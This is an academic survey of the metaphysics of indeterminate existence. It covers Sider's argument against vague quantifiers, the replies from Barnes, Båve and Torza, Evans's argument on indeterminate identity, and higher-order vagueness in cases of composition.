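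Created abstract things are perhaps a harder case for these accounts. Korman (2013), in *The vagueness argument against abstract artifacts*, describes them as objects with no location that people deliberately bring into existence, and gives musical works, stories, recipes and software as plausible examples. A composer may work on a symphony for months, and at some point it may be unclear whether there is a symphony yet. If symphonies never have a location, these accounts can't say that the symphony definitely exists and only its location is vague.

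A defender of the status response could deny that there are any such things. This is not absurd, since many people would say that a hollow is just a way for clay to be shaped, and Korman allows that each example of a created abstract thing is open to dispute. The defender could also posit a proto-hollow that definitely exists, though it is vague whether it is a hollow. But they would then have to add a new kind of object for each of the other cases, such as shadows, fights and symphonies. Philosophers who accept indeterminate existence can give one explanation for all these cases.

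The objection applies to universalism as well as to the status response. Universalism implies that the blocks have a fusion, but it doesn't settle how many hollows or shadows there are. Sider, too, must deny that there are such things, identify them with things that definitely exist, or give them exact beginnings. So Kovacs's cases also give us reason to doubt the premise that it is never indefinite what exists.

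### Having a colour but no exact colour

Jessica Wilson's account adds no objects and relies on the difference between a general property, or "determinable", and the more specific "determinates" that fall under it. Being red is a determinable, and being scarlet is one of its determinates. People usually assume that anything red has exactly one specific shade of red. In *Indeterminacy in the World*, Wilson suggests that metaphysical indeterminacy occurs when something has a determinable but none of its determinates, or more than one. According to Warom's *Sort of but Sort of Not* (2015), the account also requires the determinable to be fundamental, so having it can't just be a matter of having one determinate or another.

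Mount Everest is one of Wilson's examples. She can say that Everest has the general property of having a boundary without having a unique precise one, whereas Barnes and Williams have to give every mountain an exact boundary. Wilson's account therefore has an advantage for anyone who thinks that mountains are fuzzy. It also explains the fuzziness in terms of properties instead of treating it as basic.

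Warom is not convinced that this explains much, since on the ordinary notion, anything with a general property also has a specific form of it. According to Warom, Wilson treats Everest as having several precise boundaries at once. But precise boundaries seem to exclude one another, and having several would be rather like being in several places. It might be better to say that Everest has no precise boundary, but then each claim that it has a particular one looks false instead of indeterminate. Warom suggests counting such a claim as false only if the thing has a rival specific property. The claims about Everest would then be neither true nor false, so bivalence would fail.

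Warom also describes a leaf that is on the border between red and orange but is definitely not blue. If the leaf has only the general property of being coloured and no specific colour, nothing explains why it is definitely not blue. Wilson would need a narrower general property that covers only red and orange, and another for every other pair of colours that a leaf could fall between. Warom objects that this requires an enormous number of fundamental general properties.

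The account seems best suited to physics. Calosi and Wilson (2019) argue that, unlike supervaluationist approaches, it can cover every source of quantum indeterminacy. Romano (2025), in *Multi-field as a Determinable*, applies it to the wave function, understood as a physical entity spread through ordinary space. This entity has no definite values at a location until a particle arrives there. In each case, something definitely exists but lacks a definite value for one of its properties.

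### Whether existence could work like colour

That also makes Wilson's account hard to extend to existence. To treat the blocks' fusion like Everest, we would have to say that it has some general property, perhaps "having an existence status", without definitely existing or definitely not existing. But only something that exists can have a property. Warom's repaired rule has the same limitation, because it applies to claims that a given thing has a given property, and "there is a fusion" isn't about any given thing.

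One could instead give the general property to the two blocks. Perhaps they stand in a general relation whose specific forms are composing something and composing nothing, but they stand in neither specific form. This avoids the problem of the missing bearer, since both blocks definitely exist. But then it is neither true nor false that they compose something. Without a proto-whole, it is also neither true nor false that there is a third thing, so existence is indeterminate. Wilson's account would then explain how existence could be indeterminate, not avoid the indeterminacy.

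The bearer could also be the world as a whole, with the general property of containing some number of concrete things. If the world had two specific forms of this property, it would contain, for example, exactly two concrete things and also exactly three, which is a contradiction. If it had none, it would contain some number of concrete things but no particular number. It is also hard to believe that the general property is fundamental, since the number of things in a world seems to depend on which things it contains.

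Wilson's account combines well with Carmichael's. The proto-whole definitely exists, so it could have the general property of being either simple or composite without having either specific one. Existence would remain definite while composition was vague in the world itself, so the exact beginning would no longer have to match a limit in the use of a word. The combination requires accepting both Wilson's unusual general properties and Carmichael's unusual objects.

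### Comparing the costs

The main problems for believers in indeterminate existence are complications in logic or a reliance on unexplained basic notions. The status response avoids these problems and keeps "there is" precise, but it implies that there are things nobody would list when describing a half-built chair. This is awkward for believers in restricted composition, most of whom hold the view because it fits what people ordinarily think there is.

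The choice depends on what else a philosopher believes. Someone who thinks that the future is open in itself already accepts metaphysical indeterminacy, and may as well apply it to whether the chair exists. An eternalist accepts that future things exist, but still needs to account for the case where the worker stops halfway. Carmichael's view is probably the best available form of restricted composition for someone who thinks that all vagueness comes from words and that composition has no sharp beginning, provided that an exact beginning is easier to believe for proto-wholes than for chairs.

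## Whether indeterminate existence is a contradiction

Carmichael's argument for proto-wholes relies on the claim that an unrestricted "there is" can't have two precisifications. That claim comes from Sider, whose defence of it is the best-known argument that indeterminate existence involves a contradiction. If his defence fails, there is much less need for proto-wholes.

### Sider's argument about domains

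The domain of a quantifier is the collection of things it ranges over. Someone who looks into a fridge and says "there is no milk" is restricting the domain to things in the fridge. Sider is concerned with the unrestricted "there is", whose domain is supposed to include everything.

Suppose it is indefinite whether the two blocks have a fusion, and that this is because "there is" has two precisifications, ∃1 and ∃2. "There is something larger than either block" is true on ∃1 and false on ∃2. The natural explanation is that the domain of ∃1 contains something larger than either block and the domain of ∃2 doesn't. But anyone who gives this explanation has said that there is something larger than either block. Sider (2009), in *Against Vague and Unnatural Existence*, adds that if people can properly assert the explanation, it must be determinately true. It would then be determinately true that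 there is something larger than either block, which contradicts the supposition that this is indefinite.

Castillo-Gamboa divides the argument into two principles:

- **Domains:** if "there is" has two different precisifications, then something is in the domain of one and not in the domain of the other.
- **Unrestricted:** every precisification of "there is" has everything in its domain.

There can't be two precisifications, because Domains implies that one of them would omit something and Unrestricted implies that neither would.

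Sider points out that "bald" does not run into this trouble. Everyone agrees that the people in its candidate sets exist, and the only question is which set the word picks out. But a description of the precisifications of "there is" must use "there is" or an equivalent, so it will be vague on the point in dispute.

Sider admits that the argument shows at most that the precisifications of "there is" can't be different domains. One suggestion is that they are instead translations of whole sentences. Suppose that a scale measures how firmly things are attached, and that the blocks score 0.8, a borderline case. "Something is composed of the blocks" could have a strict translation, "some object whose parts are all attached to at least degree 0.9 is composed of the blocks", which is false. It could also have a lenient translation, "the blocks are attached to at least degree 0.7", which is true.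 Sider objects that the lenient translation doesn't mention a third object, so it doesn't look like a more precise version of the original sentence. This is plausible, but Sider calls it an undefended intuition and isn't confident in it.

### Barnes's reply

Barnes (2013), in *Metaphysically Indeterminate Existence*, keeps the idea that "there is" has several precisifications but denies that their domains determinately differ. Suppose that *a* determinately exists and that it is unsettled whether *b* exists. In the example of the blocks, *a* stands for the blocks and *b* for their fusion. One precisification, ∃1, ranges over *a* and *b*, and another, ∃2, ranges over *a* alone.

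Sider would say that b is in one domain and missing from the other. But only existing things can be in a domain. Since it is unsettled whether b exists, it is unsettled whether there is a domain containing both a and b, and therefore whether ∃1 has a domain. So it is unsettled whether ∃1 and ∃2 have different domains.

Barnes considers what is true from the perspective of each precisification, much as we can ask what would be true if a certain possible world were actual. From the perspective of ∃1, b exists, so ∃1 covers everything and ∃2 omits something. From the perspective of ∃2, b does not exist, so ∃2 covers everything and "the domain containing a and b" describes nothing. Neither quantifier is restricted from its own perspective. Similarly, if one precisification of "red" applies to a certain rose and a stricter one doesn't, the stricter one is too strict only from the perspective of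 the other.

The reply depends on reading "it is indeterminate whether b exists" de dicto. On that reading, it is also indeterminate whether the name "b" refers to anything. If the claim were de re, b would be a thing missing from the domain of ∃2, so ∃2 would be restricted. Barnes agrees that Sider's conclusion would then follow.

If ∃1 and ∃2 are not domains, we need to know what they are. Barnes thinks they must be determinately distinct, since otherwise they couldn't serve as two precisifications. The proposal is to distinguish them by descriptions that fix what a quantifier ranges over. The description for ∃1 is roughly the instruction to be bold and take everything, including whatever exists only indeterminately. A cautious instruction would be to take only what determinately exists. These instructions are different even if it is unsettled whether following them produces different collections.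 Similarly, "everyone in the house" and "everyone in the house who pays rent" are different descriptions, whether or not anyone lives there for free.

One might object that ∃2 also satisfies the bold instruction, since b doesn't exist according to ∃2 and a is therefore everything there is. Barnes replies by comparing determinacy to possibility. Even in a world without unicorns, it can be true that there could have been unicorns, because what is possible depends on other worlds too. Similarly, whether something exists determinately depends on all the precisifications. It is still true according to ∃2 that b's existence is indeterminate, because b exists according to ∃1. So ∃2 doesn't include the indeterminate cases, and it doesn't satisfy the instruction.

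"Whatever exists only indeterminately" sounds de re, as if there were half-existing things to include. Barnes acknowledges this and says that a careful version of the instruction would be more complicated and probably counterfactual. Perhaps it would be to include whatever there would be if every unsettled question of existence had the answer "yes". This seems workable for the blocks, where there is only one such question. Its meaning is less clear when a "yes" to one question requires a "no" to another, as when it is determinate that only one thing exists but indeterminate which.

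### Whether the domains have to differ determinately

Castillo-Gamboa is sceptical of Barnes's reply because it shows at most that ∃1 and ∃2 don't determinately differ in their domains, whereas Domains requires only that they differ. In the theory that Barnes developed with Williams, every sentence is true or false, even when it is unsettled which. So Domains could be true without being determinately true, and Sider's argument might succeed.

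This complaint works against only some versions of the argument. In Sider's 2009 version, the believer in vague quantifiers asserts that the domains differ, to explain how a sentence can be true on one precisification and false on the other. Barnes does not assert this, so the argument does not apply to her. In Castillo-Gamboa's version, Sider supplies Domains as a premise, so Barnes cannot answer the argument just by declining to assert it.

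But Sider also needs Unrestricted, and on Barnes's picture the two principles are never true together. The candidate worlds of Barnes and Williams's theory make this easy to check:

| Principle | World with b | World without b |
|---|---|---|
| Domains | true, because b is in the domain of ∃1 only | false, because nothing is in one domain and not the other |
| Unrestricted | false, because ∃2 omits b | true, because every domain there is includes everything |
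| Both together | false | false |

It is therefore determinate that at least one principle is false, but indeterminate which. Castillo-Gamboa is right that Barnes can't simply reject Domains. To complete the reply, Barnes must add that if there is such a thing as b, then Unrestricted is false.

Jeff Russell argues against Unrestricted in the manuscript "Vague Existence", which Castillo-Gamboa summarises. Unrestricted parallels the principle that every precisification of "red" applies to every red thing. In classical logic, a borderline tomato is either red or not. If it is red, the stricter precisifications omit a red thing, but nobody thinks that this disqualifies them. Only omitting something determinately red would do so. Russell concludes that a precisification of "there is" can likewise omit something that exists, and that anyone who assumes otherwise begs the question.

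Castillo-Gamboa has some sympathy with Russell's argument, which seems to identify what is wrong with Unrestricted. We can point to the tomato that a strict precisification of "red" omits, but we can't point to anything that ∃2 omits. If the indeterminacy is de dicto, however, we should expect this difference. The argument is less useful to van Inwagen, whose three-valued logic doesn't guarantee that the tomato is either red or not. But he doesn't need it, because he thinks quantifiers have no semantic values and so have nothing to make precise.

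*To Be or Not to Be*, a thesis from the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, objects to both sides. It distinguishes weak variation between domains, where they differ mainly in size, from strong variation, where something in one domain satisfies a certain predicate and nothing in the other does. The thesis argues that it can be indeterminate whether domains vary only if the variation is strong, but that Sider and Barnes both end up imagining weak variation because they assume that something determinately exists.

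The blocks seem to meet the stronger requirement. With ∃1, something satisfies "is larger than either block", and with ∃2 nothing does, although both blocks determinately exist. Barnes uses domains of different sizes just to keep the discussion simple, and the view does not require them. In a footnote, Barnes describes a world where it is determinate that exactly one thing exists but indeterminate which thing it is. One precisification would then contain only a and the other only b.

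### Whether unsettled language could do the same work

Barnes believes this answer to Sider is available only if the indeterminacy is in the world. If that is right, people who think existence can be indeterminate have a reason to accept metaphysical indeterminacy. This would reverse the usual reasoning, in which the apparent absurdity of indeterminate existence counts against metaphysical indeterminacy.

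Loss, in *Against ‘Against ‘Against Vague Existence’’*, imagines a list of everything that exists, containing three things, a, b and c. One precisification of "bald" applies only to a and b, and another applies to all three, but c exists on both. If "exists" had precisifications of this kind, one of them would apply only to a and b, which would be wrong because c is on the list. Unsettled meaning can therefore affect how we classify the things on the list, but not which things are on it. If the world itself is unsettled, though, there may be no settled list to begin with.

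Someone who thinks all indeterminacy comes from language could try to lengthen the list by letting ∃1 range over merely possible things. But then "there is a unicorn" would be true on ∃1 if unicorns are possible. Barnes calls such expressions "pseudo-quantifiers" because they look like quantifiers but are meant to range over things that don't exist.

Båve's *How to Precisify Quantifiers* offers a more promising account based on language. Båve defines a precise quantifier by stipulating rules for it rather than listing a domain. For example, we could introduce "there is-7" with the usual logical rules for "there is" and a further rule that there is-7 something composed of some objects if and only if they are attached to at least degree 0.7. "There is-9" has the same rules, with 0.9 in place of 0.7. If the blocks are attached to degree 0.8, there is-7 something that they compose, but there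 is-9 nothing that they compose. The sentences with "there is-7" and "there is-9" have the same form as the original, so Sider's complaint about translations doesn't apply.

Båve grants that there is-7 something outside the domain of "there is-9", but it doesn't follow that there is something outside that domain in the ordinary sense of "there is". That claim is indeterminate because it is true on one precisification and false on another. Båve argues that requiring everything to be definitely in the domain of every precisification amounts to requiring "there is" to be precise. So Båve reaches much the same conclusion as Barnes about domains without putting any indeterminacy in the world.

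A stipulation can tell people when to say "there is-7 something that the blocks compose", but it can't create a third object. If there is no such object, "there is-7" seems to be a word for attachment with the grammar of a quantifier. Sider's second argument against vague existence develops this worry. On the theory of meaning that Sider takes from Lewis, a word has the meaning that best combines fit with how people use it and "naturalness", which is how well a meaning matches the real divisions in the world. Precisifications are candidate meanings that tie on both counts. Quantifiers occur in every successful theory so far, so Sider concludes that "there is" has one outstandingly natural meaning, which would break any tie.

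Båve could reply that many meanings for "there is" are equally natural, a view Eli Hirsch calls quantifier variance. Sider grants that this would answer the complaint about translations. But the view is hard to accept for anyone who thinks that ontology is about more than a choice of language. Barnes doesn't need it, because someone who believes the world is unsettled can accept that "there is" has a single best meaning and add that the world doesn't settle what exists.

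In *Quantifier Variance, Vague Existence, and Metaphysical Vagueness*, Sud separates the positive claim that there is vagueness in the world from the negative claim that the vagueness isn't due to our descriptions or knowledge. Sud argues, using only logical vocabulary, that vague existence requires the positive claim, so believers in quantifier variance must accept it even if they reject the negative one. If Sud is right, the more important half of Barnes's conclusion is true, namely that existence can't be vague in a perfectly settled world, even though language may contribute to the vagueness.

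### Torza's super-vague existence

Torza tries a different way of preserving vague existence within a theory of precisifications, accepting every step of Sider's argument except the last. Sider supposes that "there is" is vague, derives a contradiction and concludes that it is not vague. That inference is good if every sentence is true or false. But if a sentence can be indeterminate, the contradiction shows only that the supposition isn't true, and it could still be indeterminate whether "there is" is vague.

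For that to be so, it must be vague what precisifications there are. This can happen with expressions other than "there is". The precisifications of "blue" could be taken to correspond to the wavelengths from 450 to 490 nanometres or, just as well, to those from 455 to 495. Torza adds that if the facts about precisifications were always precise, nobody could be a borderline case of being borderline bald, which seems wrong.

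If Sider repeats the argument one level up, against the claim that it is vague whether "there is" is vague, the last step has the same gap, as it does in every later repetition. Torza calls existence "super-vague" if this continues without end, so that at each level the claim that existence is vague to that order is neither true nor false.

Loss replies with an imaginary debate. Alex thinks that "exists" is vague because its meaning is unsettled, and Ted asks for two precisifications. Alex can produce one, but not a second that includes a further object, since that would imply that the further object exists. So Alex says that it is vague what precisifications there are. Ted then asks for two precisifications of "precisification", and Alex faces the same problem. Because the problem recurs at every level, Alex can never assert that super-vague existence is a case of unsettled meaning. Loss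 concludes that super-vague existence can't serve as a counterexample to Sider, although this doesn't prove that "there is" is precise.

Loss also objects to Torza's formal model, which has a stock of two objects and some precisifications whose domains include only one of them. Loss argues that if both objects are in the stock, then both exist. This objection seems weaker, because Torza could reply, as Nicholas Smith could about the fuzzy domain, that items in a model only need to represent what might exist. But this reply doesn't help Alex answer Ted.

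Loss thinks that the idea works much better if the indeterminacy is in the world. Suppose it is unsettled whether c exists. A set depends on its members, so it is also unsettled whether there is a set of a, b and c. It is then unsettled whether any set has that set as a member, and so on without end. So it is unsettled at every level whether there are two precisifications, and the unsettled existence of c explains why. Loss shows that this explanation is available both to people who believe in a half-way kind of existence and to Barnes and Williams.

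Barnes and Williams's theory also allows it to be determinately true that it is indeterminate whether the blocks have a fusion, because one candidate world contains a fusion and another doesn't. Only the claim that "there is" has two different domains stays unsettled at every level. For Torza, however, the claim that it is vague whether the blocks have a fusion can never be true, so super-vague existence is a poor fit for people who think they can recognise a half-built chair as a case of vague existence.

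In *A Flaw in Sider's Vagueness Argument for Perdurantism*, Harold Noonan (2025) reaches a related conclusion about language by looking at how Sider counts. He considers a world of two simples in which it is indeterminate whether they have a fusion. If all vagueness comes from language and logical words are precise, then by the inference Carmichael uses to argue for proto-wholes, there is definitely something that is a borderline fusion of the simples. It can't be either simple, so there are determinately three concrete things, and the number of things is not indefinite.

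Noonan uses this against Sider, who held that view of vagueness in 2001. If Noonan is right, Sider can't argue from vague composition to an indefinite number of things, and so can't use the count to refute restricted composition. Lewis's original argument survives, because Lewis assumed that "part of" is precise as well. Someone who believes in indeterminate existence must attribute it to "there is" or to the world, since vague predicates can't produce it.

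*Imprecise Quantification* (2019) resists Sider's argument without taking sides on the source of the indeterminacy. It reconstructs the argument in two ways and finds that each version relies on assumptions that a defender of vague quantification can reject. Since there are so many independent ways to block the argument, it is hard to maintain that indeterminate existence is a plain contradiction. Sider's challenge to describe the precisifications is still fair, however, and Barnes's answer relies on the instruction to be bold and is no clearer than that instruction.

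### From indeterminate existence to indeterminate identity

Even if Sider's argument fails, indeterminate existence might lead to a contradiction in another way. Williams (2006), in *Multiple actualities and ontically vague identity*, adapts an argument of Hawley's to show that indeterminate existence implies indeterminate identity. Consider two sets. The first contains everything that is not a set, and the second contains all of those things except the fusion of the two blocks. Sets are identical if and only if they have the same members. If the blocks have a fusion, it belongs only to the first set, so the sets differ. If the blocks have no fusion, nothing is left out of the second set, so the sets are identical. So if it is indeterminate whether the blocks have a fusion, it is indeterminate whether the sets are identical.

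This is a problem because Gareth Evans published a very short argument in 1978 that identity can't be indeterminate. Van Inwagen presents it with an example from Terence Parsons (not the Parsons who wrote *Fuzzy mereology*). A driver swerves to avoid a pile of trash. A cleanup crew pushes the trash around, taking some away and mixing in some more, and the next day the driver passes a pile. There seems to be no answer to whether it is the same pile. Call the first day's pile Trashers and the second day's pile Rubbers. Evans's argument then runs:

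1. It is indeterminate whether Trashers is Rubbers.
2. So Trashers has the property of being indeterminately identical to Rubbers.
3. It is not indeterminate whether Rubbers is Rubbers.
4. So Rubbers doesn't have the property of being indeterminately identical to Rubbers.
5. So Trashers is not Rubbers, because identical things have all the same properties.

Anyone who accepts the first line must therefore conclude that there are two piles. Van Inwagen explains that this is damaging because people should assert only what they take to be determinately true. Believers in indeterminate identity who assert the conclusion must take it to be determinate that the piles are different, which contradicts the first line. The same reasoning applied to the sets would show that they are different, and so that the blocks have a fusion.

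Van Inwagen rejects the fourth line of Evans's argument, which says that Rubbers lacks the property of being indeterminately identical to Rubbers. His principle is that if x has a property, and it is indeterminate whether y is identical to x, then it can't be determinately true that y lacks the property. Trashers is indeterminately identical to Rubbers, and so has the property in question. It therefore can't be determinately true that Rubbers lacks it. The fourth line is neither false nor determinately true, so Evans is not entitled to assert it.

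The principle is reasonable for someone who already believes in indeterminate identity, but it has an odd result. In van Inwagen's formal theory, Rubbers definitely has the property of being identical to itself but does not definitely have the property of being identical to Rubbers. He defends this by saying that these are different properties, since everything has the first and at most one thing has the second.

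He also says that the burden of proof is on Evans, and compares the argument to Zeno's arguments against motion. If someone offers a proof that nothing moves, it is more reasonable to suspect the proof than to doubt that things move. The comparison is less persuasive than the principle, because we see things move but don't see that there is no answer to whether two piles are the same. Van Inwagen doesn't believe in piles of trash, except as a loose way of speaking. His own example, in *Material Beings*, was a person who enters a device called the Cabinet, where it is indeterminate whether the person who comes out is the same one.

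Williams wants an answer that keeps classical logic and the principle that identical things share all their properties, and starts from a familiar point about possibility. It is contingent that the number of planets is eight, since there could have been more. It doesn't follow that some number is only contingently identical to eight. The phrase "the number of planets" refers to different numbers in different possible situations, so we can't always infer from a sentence containing it that a particular number has a certain property.

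Names can behave in the same way when the world is unsettled. Williams imagines an amoeba, Sue, that splits in two. One of the resulting amoebas, called Sally, goes west, and the other, called Sandy, goes east. Suppose Sue survives the split, but the world leaves it unsettled which way Sue went. At one candidate world, the eastern amoeba is Sue, so "Sandy" refers to Sue. At the other, the eastern amoeba is new, so "Sandy" refers to the new one. "Sue is Sandy" is true at one world and false at the other, so it is indeterminate.

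Evans's third line is true in this case, because at each world the eastern amoeba is identical to itself. But the fourth line doesn't follow. Whichever amoeba "Sandy" refers to, that amoeba is the eastern one at one world and the western one at the other, so it does have the property of being indeterminately identical to Sandy. The people who introduced the name did nothing wrong, since they pointed at an amoeba in a definite place, but it was unsettled in the world itself which amoeba was there.

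Williams extends this to existence with van Inwagen's dying cat. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the cat is still alive, and so whether there is a cat on the mat or only simples that used to compose one. "The set of everything on the mat" picks out a set that includes the cat at one candidate world and a set without the cat at the other. "The set of everything on the mat other than the cat" picks out the set without the cat at both worlds. So it is indeterminate whether the two phrases pick out the same set, but there is no pair of sets for which it is indeterminate whether they are the same set.

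Williams's reply resembles Barnes's answer to Sider. In both, a fixed description covers different things depending on how the world is settled, and the contradiction appears only if we treat the description as naming a definite thing. Williams's reply therefore suits anyone who already accepts an unsettled world, while van Inwagen's is available to people who give up classical logic.

Williams admits to defending only indeterminate identity statements, which are indeterminate because of what their names refer to. Evans asked whether the world itself could be vague, so a critic might object that he meant to rule out objects that are indeterminately identical, not statements of this kind. Williams replies that the statements are what matter, so long as the world is the reason for their indeterminacy. This seems right for the dying cat. The argument from existence to identity produced an indeterminate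 statement about sets, and we can explain it without believing in two sets that are indeterminately identical.

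## Whether there can be clear cases of indeterminate existence

Defenders of indeterminate existence usually argue from examples. They take it to be clear that at some moment the drifting blocks neither definitely have a fusion nor definitely lack one. But if every case is determinately a whole, determinately not a whole or determinately indeterminate, there are two sharp lines, one where the indeterminate cases begin and one where they end. Many people accepted indeterminate existence because they couldn't believe in even one such line. Castillo-Gamboa also argues that a single clear case of indeterminate existence leads to a contradiction.

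### Two lines instead of one

In the earlier example of the drifting blocks, their fusion first exists at the 400th moment at one candidate world, at the 401st at another, and so on up to the 600th. Up to the 399th moment, it is determinate that the blocks have no fusion, and from the 600th, it is determinate that they have one. The matter therefore first becomes unsettled at exactly the 400th moment, and this seems about as arbitrary as a fusion suddenly appearing.

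The basic logic of Barnes and Williams's theory makes these lines exact. Their rules for "determinately" are those of S5, a standard logic of necessity in which whatever is possible is necessarily possible. Similarly, in their theory, whatever is indeterminate is determinately indeterminate. This holds because the model has one fixed set of candidate worlds. If the blocks have a fusion at some of these worlds and not at others, that remains so whichever world is actualized. Van Inwagen's three-valued table also makes whatever is indeterminate determinately indeterminate.

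Barnes and Williams point out that a believer in the open future can accept exact lines and say that there is always a fact about which future events are open. Exact lines are more awkward for composition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness observes that "borderline" behaves like any other vague predicate and can generate its own sorites paradox. If the blocks are a borderline case at one moment, it is hard to believe they weren't one a moment earlier, and repeating this step leads back to blocks that are plainly apart.

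### Sparky

Barnes and Williams discuss the problem with the example of Sparky, a borderline part of you. Four claims about Sparky look similar:

1. Sparky is part of you, or Sparky is not part of you.
2. Determinately, Sparky is part of you, or determinately, Sparky is not part of you.
3. Determinately, Sparky is part of you, or determinately, Sparky is not part of you, or it is indeterminate whether Sparky is part of you.
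4. It is determinate that Sparky is determinately part of you, or determinate that Sparky is determinately not part of you, or determinate that it is indeterminate.

Classical logic guarantees the first claim. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, and only the second would give Sparky a settled status, though someone might object that the first already does. Classical logic also guarantees the third claim, which a sceptic may complain sorts everything into three neat categories.

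A believer in indeterminacy can reply that the sceptic has repeated the same mistake. The compartments are neat only if the fourth claim is true, and the believer can deny that it follows from the third. If the sceptic moves up another level, the believer can give the same reply. Barnes and Williams think the sceptic never wins this exchange but admit that it has drawbacks. The believer has to make sense of phrases such as "determinately indeterminately determinate", and there are now any number of statuses instead of two simple options. The sceptic may also find a principle that connects the levels. Carmichael's argument about super-definite cases can do this, because if it is right, there is an exact boundary around the cases that are definite at every level.

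The other response is to reject the sceptic's question. Barnes and Williams deny that indeterminacy is a third status, and asking whether Sparky determinately has it seems to treat it as one. So they suggest a believer could say that repeating "determinately" adds nothing meaningful. One of them is attracted to this view.

There are two ways to develop it. The stricter way is to ban repeating "determinately". But in Barnes and Williams's formal language for this purpose, "determinately" also can't follow "possibly" or "necessarily", so the language can't express the claim that you might have had indeterminate parts. The milder way is to allow the repetition but hold that "determinately determinately" means the same as "determinately". S5 is then the right logic and the fourth claim is true, but it adds nothing to the third. This seems a reasonable view of the word, but it doesn't remove the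 difference in the model between the 399th moment, when no candidate world has a fusion, and the 400th, when one does. A defender would have to add that the candidate worlds are only an aid to reasoning, and that not every difference in the model matches a difference in the world.

### Indeterminacy at every level

The response that allows indeterminacy at every level needs a weaker logic than S5. Barnes and Williams explain how to get one by letting the set of candidates vary from world to world. For example, at a world where the fusion first exists at a certain moment, the candidates might be the worlds where it first exists within 100 moments of that moment.

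Suppose the fusion first exists at the 500th moment. The candidates run from the 400th to the 600th, as before, so it is indeterminate whether there is a fusion at the 410th moment. But one candidate is the world at which the fusion first exists at the 600th moment. Relative to that world, the candidates run from the 500th to the 700th, and none has a fusion as early as the 410th moment, so it is determinate there that no fusion exists at that moment. It is therefore indeterminate whether the 410th moment is an indeterminate case, and there is no sharp boundary at the 400th moment between determinate non-existence and indeterminate existence.

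The same reasoning applies to every other moment. At the world where the fusion starts at the 600th moment, there is determinately no fusion before the 500th moment. At the world where it starts at the 400th, the candidates run from the 300th to the 500th, so there is determinately a fusion from the 500th moment on. Both worlds are candidates, so no moment is determinately indeterminate. With the simplest rule for choosing candidates, then, making it indeterminate where the indeterminate stretch begins and ends removes every clear case of indeterminacy. A different rule could leave some clear cases in the middle.

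### God on Mont Blanc

Benovsky (2014), in *Vague Objects with Sharp Boundaries*, argues that everyone who places vagueness in the world ends up with sharp lines. He borrows a story from Mark Heller in which an all-knowing, truthful and helpful God walks down Mont Blanc in tiny steps, saying "I am on Mont Blanc" after each one. At some step God must stop saying it. God may then say that the matter is indeterminate, if there are three truth values, or that the sentence is slightly less than true, if there are degrees of truth. In either case, there is an exact last step at which "I am on Mont Blanc" is simply true. Benovsky concludes that these theories only postpone the problem, and that epistemicism starts with an advantage because it openly accepts a sharp line and keeps classical logic.

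The objection clearly applies to van Inwagen's three values. Benovsky intends it to cover theories like Barnes's too, and it does cover the version with S5. But Barnes and Williams keep classical logic, so they avoid the further disadvantage he attributes to many-valued theories.

The story is less convincing if there is indeterminacy at every level. At some steps, it will be indeterminate whether God is determinately on the mountain. If God's rule is to say only what is determinate, God doesn't clearly break it by speaking at those steps, or clearly fail to be helpful by keeping quiet. God still has to stop talking at some exact step, but that could be a choice that doesn't correspond to any boundary on the mountain.

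It is also doubtful that such lines are a special problem for existence. *Why the Vagueness Argument is Unsound* (2010) presents an argument for universalism from higher-order vagueness, but says that a parallel argument supports "unrestricted baldness", and concludes that the original is unsound. An objection that would also make us count everyone as bald must contain a mistake, even if the mistake is hard to identify.

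### The argument from determinate vagueness

Castillo-Gamboa's argument grants for the sake of discussion that Sider's argument about domains fails. PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers' work, lists the paper as forthcoming in *Oxford Studies in Metaphysics*. It uses the word "open" for any claim that is not determinately false. In plain words, the argument runs:

1. If restricted composition is true, there is a clear case of vague composition: some things for which it is determinate both that it is vague whether they have a fusion and that nothing is a borderline fusion of them.
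2. If there is a clear case, it is open that existence is "negatively vague".
3. It is not open that existence is negatively vague.
4. So restricted composition is false.

The first premise builds on Sider's series of tiny steps from separate pieces to a finished whole. Castillo-Gamboa adds that people seem to know that particular cases, such as the half-built chair, are borderline and that no borderline fusion is present in them. Most philosophers of vagueness think people can know only what is determinate. On van Inwagen's view, the example could instead be simples gradually becoming arranged like a person.

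Negative vagueness is easiest to understand by comparison with contingency. What exists can be contingent in two ways. Something that exists might not have existed, as is true of you. Or there might have been something that doesn't in fact exist, such as a sister of an only child. Likewise, existence is positively vague if there is something for which it is open that it doesn't exist. It is negatively vague if it is open that there is something that doesn't in fact exist.

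Positive vague existence is the de re claim that Carmichael calls absurd. Castillo-Gamboa is more cautious, arguing that people should assert only what is determinate, so nobody can properly say "this exists, and it is vague whether it exists". But a claim that nobody can properly assert might still be true, so the argument does not rule out positive vague existence.

The words "in fact" need to be more precise. Castillo-Gamboa replaces them with "the truths", meaning all the true propositions taken together. Existence is negatively vague if the truths are such that it is open that there is something whose non-existence is one of them.

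### Two worlds

A model with two candidate worlds shows how the argument works. As in the discussion of Sider, *a* stands for the blocks and *b* for their fusion. One world contains only *a*, and the other contains both *a* and *b*.

| Claim | World with a alone | World with a and b | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The blocks have a fusion | false | true | indeterminate |
| Existence is positively vague | false | true | indeterminate |
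| Existence is negatively vague | true | false | indeterminate |
| Existence is vague in one way or the other | true | true | determinately true |
| It is open that existence is negatively vague | true | true | determinately true |

Positive vagueness holds only in candidates where *b* exists, because *b* is then something that another candidate lacks. This agrees with van Inwagen's view that "there is a borderline existent" is indeterminate. Negative vagueness holds only in candidates without *b*, where "*b* doesn't exist" is true but it is still open whether *b* exists.

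The second premise generalises this result. If it is vague whether the blocks have a fusion, it is open that they have none, so there is a candidate world where they have none. Because this is a clear case, it is still vague at that world whether they have a fusion; otherwise, the matter might be settled there. Nothing at that world is a fusion or borderline fusion of the blocks, so everything there is determinately not their fusion. Any fusion they might turn out to have must therefore be something that doesn't exist at that world. This is negative vagueness, and since the world is a candidate, it is open that existence is negatively vague.

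The third premise rests on two principles. One, which Castillo-Gamboa calls Logical Determinism, is that a logical truth containing "there is" remains true when any precisification of "there is" replaces the original. Even defenders of vague quantifiers seem to accept this, since Båve gives all the precisifications the same logical rules. One such logical truth is that there is nothing whose non-existence is among the truths.

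According to the other principle, if a sentence is open and "there is" is the only expression in it that could have several precisifications, then the sentence is true on at least one of them. At the world with *a* alone, it is open that there is something whose non-existence is among the truths. This must then be true on some precisification of "there is", but by Logical Determinism it can't be true on any. So the third premise seems to follow.

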